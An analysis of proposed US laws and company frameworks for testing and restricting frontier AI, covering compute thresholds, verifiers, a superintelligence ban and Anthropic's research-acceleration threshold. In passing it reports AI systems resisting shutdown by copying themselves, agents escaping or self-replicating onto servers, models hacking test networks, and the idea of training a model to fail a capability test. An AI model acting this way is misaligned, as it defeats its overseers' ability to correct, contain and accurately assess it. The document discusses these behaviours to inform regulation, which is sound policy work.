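A fixed compute screen misses more dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If it selected only 50% of them, even a perfect test would catch just half of all dangerous models, fewer than the mediocre test caught at the start. If lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations raised the share selected to 95%, the mediocre test would catch 71% of all dangerous models, though on Kumar and Manning's forecast the regulator would have about twice as many models to test by the end of 2028. A power to designate models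 below the threshold, as in the EU, would also help. If officials found half of the 20 dangerous models the screen originally missed, the number caught would rise from 60 to 67.5.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025. The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, including one based on capability, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

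The Energy Department would set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. The programme would offer classified tests, attacks by expert "red teams" and, where feasible, blind evaluations by third parties. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

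A bad test result would not block a release, because the bill bars deployment only for failing to participate. A developer whose system copied itself across a test network could still sell it after handing over the required materials. The bill leaves any duty that depends on test results to a later law. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licences, based on what the tests found about self-replication, autonomous decision-making and automated AI development, among other things.

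The bill also defines "artificial superintelligence", which must have, or be easy to modify to have, all of these traits:

- it can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" in pursuit of broad objectives
- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains
- it could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly circumvent human control

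The first trait is close to what the time horizon is meant to measure, but the bill does not specify how long a stretch must be or how often the system must succeed. METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks also do not represent an open-ended environment well. The vagueness does little harm because the definition triggers no duty. The programme would only advise Congress on whether superintelligence was likely and how to respond, with nationalisation among the options. The definition would need much more work in a bill that made superintelligence illegal, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed.

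Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee that has S 2938, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Her support might be enough to get the bill considered there, though industry opposition could still stop it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). A wider U.S. Senate draft by Blackburn includes an evaluation programme with the same section headings as the bill.

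### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The bill also starts from a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it explicitly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then sorts developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

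| Tier | Size condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly audit; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

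Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table. Because a developer must meet both size conditions, a laboratory that spent $3 billion on research but had almost no sales would stay in the lowest tier.

Only the top tier needs an independent assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate, so size acts as a second screen. If that screen kept 90% of the dangerous models that the compute screen selected, the share caught in the earlier example would fall to 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75, or 54%.

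Under the bill, each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, and explain how it would keep them up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would approve the plan and could revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. This avoids writing into statute a test that models could outgrow within a year. But two verifiers could measure autonomy differently, and the developer chooses which one to hire. The standard is also loose, since a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

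A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and against a frontier developer of any size. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison. A final order would have to include an assessment using any methods the Secretary had published that bear on the danger, so a published replication test would become part of the legal case for stopping a model.

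The bill uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, including serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight. Its incident rule is stronger because a developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt. A developer would probably have to report an agent that copied itself to a rented server and ran there quietly. An emergency order suspending a model would also cover later models trained largely on that model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order through distillation.

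The weakest part of the bill is its procedure for updating the compute threshold. The Under Secretary must consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but may only raise it. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the thresholds as adjustable by rule, which is true only of increases. Congress would have to pass another law to cover the many Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

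### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A developer above the compute threshold that spends $3 billion a year on this research would be covered even if it had no sales. Anthropic says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, and it wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

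Covered developers would test for four risks. Two of them, loss of control and automated research and development, directly concern autonomy. An independent evaluator would see unredacted reports and the most capable models, and publish its own view of the risk. Anthropic suggests having agencies rate evaluators, and perhaps assign the best ones at random, to stop developers from hiring the most lenient one.

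A confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October uses one of the framework's options for blocking a dangerous model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report a model that could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The department would then present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release.

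That list omits automated research, so an evaluator who found that a model could replace most of a company's researchers would have to connect this finding to one of the listed dangers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary decides first, and a court may overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Anthropic's draft would give the judge the unusual role of weighing the evidence directly, including time horizons with wide error bars and replication tests on simulated networks. This protects developers from hasty officials but could be slow. The June framework suggests provisional measures or a fast-track lawsuit for imminent dangers.

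The draft would bar any other federal agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, but it covers only actions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has an interest in such a rule because it lost Claude Fable for almost three weeks in June under an order that the government never published.

### The Senate negotiations

A Senate draft under negotiation in September 2026 would go further in one respect, by imposing a general duty of care. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed Senate aides and others close to the talks. The negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority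 leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

The bill would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities". If the final text kept that wording without a compute figure, capability would determine which models the law covered, as well as being what the tests measured. Someone would then have to measure models before knowing whether the law applied to them, as under the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities. The main dispute in September was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models.

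### A speed limit on recursive self-improvement

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research.

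Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could lengthen over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026). The company is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

A waiting period delays research by less than its own length because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does. During a 60-day wait, the company would complete work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it would lose 20 days. Over five generations of models, it would lose 100 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through a detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting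 group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei had hoped in an earlier essay that slowing down might add a year or two. On this estimate, the waiting period alone would add much less than that, but a few months with each new model could still give evaluators time to find a dangerous one before it helped build its successor.

A regulator enforcing the rule would first need to know when the waiting period begins. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training, and researchers could start using one before training officially ends. Some developers also make new models by continuing to train old ones, so the law would need a way to measure whether a version has improved enough to count as new. A compute figure would be easy to check but would miss improvements in method. A capability test would catch those improvements,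 but its results would be uncertain.

The regulator would also have to determine what the model was used for. The law would have to allow safety testing during the wait, since the wait would otherwise serve little purpose, but an agent that tests a model's ability to do AI research may produce useful research in the process. The new model could also generate training data for the old one, or grade its answers, without writing any research code. The law would have to treat these as research uses and also cover smaller models distilled from the new one.

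The best evidence of compliance with most of the rule would be access logs showing which staff and agents ran the model, when, and on which projects. Logs are easier to interpret than a test of latent ability because the rule restricts what a company does with a model, which is a form of granted autonomy. But the company keeps the logs, and an outsider would struggle to tell product work from research. Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would have employee-like access, could more easily notice a mislabeled project.

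### David Sacks and the start-ups

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticized the 10^25 threshold the day Amodei's essay appeared. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, so the rules would reach developers of much less capable systems. Large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups and independent developers, which would give them an advantage.

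Anthropic's June framework already answered this by making compute only one of two conditions for imposing duties. A start-up that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, earned $50 million and spent $200 million on research would have no duties. Sacks's comparison also does not fit most of Anthropic's 2026 models. They took less than 10^26 operations to train, so a threshold near 10^27 would exempt them.

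Sacks's objection would be right about a law that used only the 10^25 compute threshold, because many start-ups can afford a training run of that size. It also has some force against the full proposal, because a young company with rich investors can spend $1 billion a year on research long before it makes a profit. But a company with that budget can afford an outside evaluator. The bigger risk for small developers is that a later Congress might keep the compute threshold and drop the condition on company size.

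### Federal override of state laws

The most contested part of these negotiations is whether a federal law should displace state laws. Supporters argue that one set of rules would cost less to follow than several. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the states' more modest experiments as a possible model for a national law. Opponents of displacing state laws fear losing those experiments. When Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier draft in June, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

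The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on fewer subjects, but with no time limit. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

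The bill's duties apply only above 10^26 training operations, but its ban on state rules covers developers of any AI model. A state therefore could not require incident reports about a highly autonomous model trained with less compute, even though federal law would not require them either. The state could perhaps still forbid the model's release, since a plain ban is not among the subjects on which the bill bars state rules, but it could not make the developer disclose the test results that would show whether the ban applied.

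The Senate draft would also override state laws, while S. 2938 has no clause on them. Under Anthropic's framework, an override would be acceptable only if the federal law were at least as strong as the framework, and only for the specific functions that law took over. Amodei wants a federal bill mainly to set minimum standards and to leave existing liability for harm intact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and would allow only the narrowest override for frontier models.

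### A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly AI revenue trains a model using 6 × 10^25 operations. The model completes week-long software tasks without help and has set up working copies of itself on a test network.

| Proposal | Result for this model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Not covered; no federal test | In committee |
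| FRONTIER Act | Not covered; officials cannot lower the threshold | In committee |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Covered; outside evaluation, and a judge could block release | Company proposal |
| Senate draft | Probably covered, as one of the most capable models | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| Amodei's speed limit | Wait of 60 to 90 days before internal research use, if it counts as a frontier model | Company proposal; Anthropic has adopted 14 days |

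The two bills introduced in Congress would both exclude the model at the first stage, regardless of its replication result. Anthropic's proposal would also exclude the model if a start-up with $100 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending had trained it. A capability-based screen, which the Senate draft may or may not include, would select the model regardless of which company trained it.

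None of the proposals appeared to have become law by early December. Modern Action's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the referral to committee as the latest action on S. 2938, and the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July. Congress must divide its attention between these and other bills, such as the AI Kill Switch Act. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

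## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and its list of forbidden traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, was introduced on 23 September 2026. It would make superintelligence, and any system with at least one of six listed traits, illegal and punishable by prison. This is close to a pure capability trigger. A test result could determine whether a system may exist at all, whereas under the two-stage proposals it determines what the developer must do next.

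### What the bill would forbid

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier outline by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that match human performance across a broad range of domains or that someone could easily modify to do so.

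The change matters because some developers think they are near that threshold. OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day the sponsors announced their plan. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A system that only matched people at most things would meet the outline's definition but not the bill's. The second definition is harder to apply because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. A prosecutor would have to rely on experts who infer that ability from lesser ones.

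The ban on traits is much broader. Del Schlangen's November 2026 article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays one, and it counts a company's internal use as deployment. The bans on possession and funding would cover people who have never trained a model, such as an investor or a university with a copy of published weights. An outside evaluator would need an exemption to hold such a model for testing.

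Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover both reckless and intentional violations.

The bill also contains a compute threshold. Stan reports that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department.

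### The traits and the systems of December 2026

Reason describes two of the six traits, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more. The sixth may be resisting shutdown. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), gives "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of the dangerous abilities they wanted to ban.

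| Trait | Test that could prove it | Do current systems show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Compare research progress with and without the system | Depends on the meaning of "automate" and "greatly" |
| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | Attack on a realistic network | Yes; two OpenAI models broke into a test network that had no planted flaw |
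| Giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Compare people working with and without the system | Depends on who the users are and what help they already have |
| Deceiving humans | Any task that rewards a false statement | Yes, read literally |
| Modifying its own functions | Ask an agent to rewrite its scaffold or retrain itself | Yes for scaffolds; small models have also altered their own weights |
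| Subverting shutdown commands (probable) | Announce a shutdown in the middle of a task | In some experiments; one group saw systems copy themselves after learning of a planned shutdown |

Read literally, several of these traits would cover ordinary products. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, deceives people every time it bluffs. A programming agent that edits its own instruction file modifies its own functions. Because one trait is enough for a crime under the Act, these loose definitions do far more harm than they would in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. That bill's similar trait on self-modification is narrower, and it counts only together with two others, in a definition that triggers no duty.

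The weapons trait is hard to test because how much a system helps depends on who uses it and what other help they have. The sponsors point out that AI has recently been used to create new viruses, which they say shows that it could help develop bioweapons. But a system that saves a trained virologist a month may add nothing for a novice who can't run a laboratory. A test therefore has to specify the user, the task and the other sources of help allowed.

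For every trait in the table, compliance depends on whether a system is judged with its safeguards in place. If a system "displays" a trait only when its public version does, a developer could comply by adding filters. But if the underlying model counts, the developer would have to remove the ability itself, and researchers still find it hard to tell whether an ability has been removed or only hidden.

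### Automating or greatly accelerating AI research

The first trait on the list covers any system with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Reason, the bill uses the term recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it. This trait is the closest the bill comes to a definition.

The word "capacity" means the rule covers what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A company that kept a capable model away from its own researchers would still violate the rule. Amodei's proposed speed limit, by contrast, would restrict only the use of a new model for research.

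"Automate" could refer to all of AI research or to any part of it. Software that takes over all of a laboratory's research, including choosing what to study, would meet either reading. The broad reading would also cover the software Google was already using in 2017 to search automatically for neural network designs. The sponsors seem to favour it. They wrote in a press release, quoted by Reason, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw what frontier laboratories are developing now. A court would give a press release little weight against the text of a statute, but a prosecutor could reasonably argue for the broad reading.

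"Greatly accelerate" requires a number, and the number depends on what someone measures. Suppose that agents do the coding in a laboratory five times as fast as its researchers did, and that coding used to take 40% of the researchers' time. Work that took 100 hours now takes 60 + 40/5 = 68 hours, so the researchers produce

1/0.68 ≈ 1.47

times as much. Tadepalli's model raises labour to the power of 0.55, so if the company has no more compute than before, its progress speeds up by a factor of

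1.47^0.55 ≈ 1.24

The same system has therefore sped up coding by a factor of five, research work by about half and overall progress by about a quarter. At trial, the prosecution would cite the first figure and the defence would cite the third. Even if coding became instantaneous, research output would rise only 1.67-fold and progress 1.32-fold, so a rule that required progress to double would never cover this system.

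The baseline matters as much as the measure, because a new agent may improve greatly on working without AI but only slightly on last year's agent. If the law compares each system with its predecessor, a company could reach full automation through a series of small, lawful steps. But nobody can properly compare a system with unaided researchers, because laboratories no longer work without AI and their staff would need time to relearn how.

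Attributing the acceleration to one system is also hard. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was being used in research. Reason accepts that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly". But the estimate concerns a company with many models, a lot of computing power and skilled staff. The same weights on a hobbyist's computer would accelerate research very little, so a jury would have to decide whether the hobbyist possesses a system with the forbidden capacity.

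### Fair notice in criminal law

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from taking away anyone's liberty without due process of law. Under the Supreme Court's "void for vagueness" doctrine, a criminal statute violates this guarantee if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it is so loosely worded that police and prosecutors can enforce it as they like.

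The nearest precedent is probably *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another", because it required judges to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate its risk, and decide how much risk was enough. The Court distinguished this clause from the many laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

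Like the invalid provision, "greatly accelerate" leaves open both how to measure acceleration and how much is enough. A company accused over the laboratory in the example could fairly argue that it couldn't tell from the statute whether a 24% gain was a crime. "Could lead to" is even vaguer, because better memory or a longer time horizon could also lead to superintelligence. Much depends on whether a court treats the six traits as a complete list or as examples.

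But a statute can be valid even if it is unclear how it applies in some cases. A defendant whose conduct clearly falls within a law usually can't challenge it for being unclear to others, so a company whose agents ran all its research would probably lose. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court upheld criminal penalties in antitrust law and observed that people's fates often depend on estimating some matter of degree correctly. Judges also tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, since companies can hire lawyers and ask an agency what a rule means, but less when the penalty is criminal.

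Requiring a guilty state of mind can also help a vague law survive a legal challenge. In American criminal law, people act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A recklessness requirement protects someone who had no idea that a model could hack, but gives much less protection to a developer who knows every fact about a model and still can't tell whether those facts meet the law's threshold of "greatly".

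A recklessness standard also works badly when tests are imprecise. A developer whose test leaves a one-in-three chance that a system is over the legal limit knows of a substantial risk, so continuing could be a crime even if the best estimate is below the limit. A competitor that ran no test could argue that it was unaware of any risk. The law would then punish the more careful company, unless it also required testing and protected developers who promptly reported a bad result and stopped.

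A developer could also violate the ban on development before knowing it, because an ability may appear only near the end of training, and by the time a test reveals it the system has already been developed. The sponsors' outline would have the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests they expect some developers to discover them afterwards. A grace period for reporting and removal would make the criminal rule much fairer.

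Britain may face the same drafting problem. In September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI. The European Convention on Human Rights requires crimes to be clearly defined. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, but they could read an unclear offence narrowly or declare it incompatible with the Convention, leaving any change to Parliament.

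### The case for a ban before harm occurs

Schlangen objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done, but the sponsors intend it to work that way. Sanders argues that the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, and Sanders's office cites the escape of more than 1,000 OpenAI agents in July. The office also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development if their models' capabilities exceeded their safeguards, and argues that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. If a superintelligent system could disempower humanity, a law that applied only after the harm would come too late to be enforced.

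*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, wants an AI agency and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). The technology think tank ITIF (2026) argues that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific advances. Casar replied to such worries that the bill would not pause all AI and could leave room for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. The pause would not cover all AI, but the list of forbidden traits, read literally, would also cover many systems trained with far less than 10^25 operations.

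Supporters reply to the complaint about vague definitions that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries require expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition to Congress, attributes this argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

American drug law supports the first half of that argument. Since 1986 it has treated some new drugs as illegal if their chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a banned one. Chemists testify on whether the two are similar, and courts have generally upheld the rule. The comparison with AI is limited because experts on AI research don't yet agree on what to measure, whereas a chemist can compare two molecules on paper. Prosecutors in these drug cases must also prove that the defendant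 knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it so, a higher standard than recklessness.

The federal ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, is a closer match in form because it listed forbidden features. An inspector could see a folding stock or a bayonet mount, so gun makers knew what the law covered. They removed the listed parts and sold otherwise similar rifles. A developer could likewise train a model to fail the test for a listed trait, which would be much harder for an inspector to detect than a removed part.

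### Definitions from the proposed department

The new department could fill in much of the missing detail. Roll Call reports that the department would write rules for AI development with advice from a scientific and technical board. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. For the first trait, the department could write a rule specifying the research tasks, the baseline and how much acceleration counts, and revise it as the tests became outdated.

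Congress would have to delegate that power clearly. Federal drug law lets officials add substances to the list of controlled drugs, and criminal liability follows. By contrast, the federal firearms agency classified bump stocks, which help a rifle fire rapidly, as machine guns, but the Supreme Court held in 2024 that the statutory definition did not cover them. An AI department that merely published its interpretation of "greatly" could similarly lose in court.

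If the trait ban took effect before the department had written its rules, developers would risk prison based on the statute's wording alone. Congress could instead let the department first decide that a particular system has a forbidden trait and order the company to stop. Only people who knowingly disobeyed the order would face prison. The company would then have notice and could challenge the test before anyone faced a criminal trial. This process would cause delay, which is serious if the system can already copy itself or improve its successor, so the department would also need emergency powers.

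### A ban on recursive self-improvement alone

Casar has since suggested a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" in early November, and in an interview released on 11 November he called a "skinny bill" on the subject "a really important priority" for the next Congress. He thought it might attract some Republicans. The full bill had long odds in September, as Cappelletti noted.

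A narrower bill would drop the traits that a poker program can meet, but it would depend entirely on the trait that is hardest to measure. According to Reason, Casar pointed to the existing bill when the interviewer asked how a ban would work. If the new bill copied the first trait from that bill, the words "automate" and "greatly" would cause the same problems.

Casar spoke of not allowing self-improvement to continue unabated until people have better control of the situation, which suggests a temporary limit on a practice instead of a permanent ban on an ability. Such a law could forbid a company to let AI agents choose, run and approve changes to the next model without a named person's decision at each stage. Inspectors could check the company's access logs and approval records, and its managers would know what they had to do.

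Such a rule would restrict only the autonomy a model is granted, so the capable model would still exist, and a thief or a careless employee could use it for the forbidden purpose. The company could also formally satisfy the rule by having a tired engineer approve hundreds of changes a day. To prevent that, the law would have to require reviewers to understand each change and have time to reject it. A prosecutor would then have to prove that a review was too superficial.

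## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The Sanders–Casar bill sets no number for "greatly accelerate", but Anthropic's safety framework sets the threshold at a doubling of the rate of AI progress. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model had not met this threshold. The next day, it told prospective investors that the company had met it.

### From replication to research

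In a safety framework, an AI developer names a dangerous ability, explains how it will judge whether a model has it, and commits to specific precautions if it does. Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted precautions into "AI Safety Levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's precautions in place in time.

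In 2023, one of Anthropic's triggers for the third level was early signs of self-replication, defined as success on half of a set of test tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic made self-replication a checkpoint instead of a trigger and added two thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one was dramatic acceleration, meaning two years of average progress in one year. Anthropic worries that faster research could bring every other danger sooner, before anyone has prepared for it.

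On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but acknowledged that this was difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy and dropped that threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company also gave up its pledge to pause, and that one executive argued unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

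Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading company to change or ignore a threshold that it crosses in a seemingly harmless way. The February rewrite fits that expectation but doesn't prove Anthropic's motive. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research and found the support inadequate. The staff survey behind the argument was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

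### The wording in force

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its threshold concerns AI that can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases:

- **Replacement:** its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
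- **Acceleration:** the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

For the acceleration test, Anthropic compares the pace with two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

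Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, "effective" compute, which combines the amount of training compute with the efficiency of the algorithms, normally grows ninefold a year. Larger training runs supply a factor of three and better algorithms another three. Two years of such progress in one year would be

9^2 = 81

If training compute still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold (81/3), which is three years of algorithmic progress (3^3) in one.

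Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so their labour has to speed up more than algorithmic progress does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that algorithmic progress must run two to three times as fast, and that labour and experimental compute matter equally. Labour must then become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Tadepalli's model gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so tripling the rate of algorithmic progress requires labour to rise by a factor of 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4, compared with nine under Cotra's assumptions.

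Anthropic's planned safeguards at this threshold include ambitious research on security, systematic checks of its models' goals and behaviour, and an "eyes on everything" system. This system would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic would publish the results in risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. None of these measures would pause training or release.

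In a separate column of the policy, Anthropic goes further and recommends that all developers show that neither a state-backed team nor any insider, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse a model to cause catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally, but it promises to follow them in some situations where it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

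### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic was already close to the threshold in the summer. In the public version of its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

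Anthropic disclosed the rest in filings for its share offering, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares version by version. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In an amendment on 2 November it admitted that this had already happened once, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

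On 9 November Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain, and it said the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. The next day, in an amendment to the share filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

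The system card and the filing are compatible because the card covers one model, while the filing covers how fast the company expects to improve its models. The acceleration test uses the words "observe or expect", so Anthropic can meet it before any model has shown the effect. A law with the same test would have to place its duties on the company, since there may be no particular model to apply them to.

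### A trigger that rests on a forecast

A regulator would have good reason to accept a forecast, because a benchmark score reflects research that finished months earlier. Several models must also appear before anyone can tell a faster trend from one unusually good release. If the duty is to log what AI agents do during research, logs that begin after the acceleration is obvious will miss the most important period.

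Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast because the company has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It also barred METR from describing forecasts of future models' results. The word "expect" does not specify a probability, so one company might act at a 30% chance of doubling and another at 80%. A third could avoid the duty by making no forecasts.

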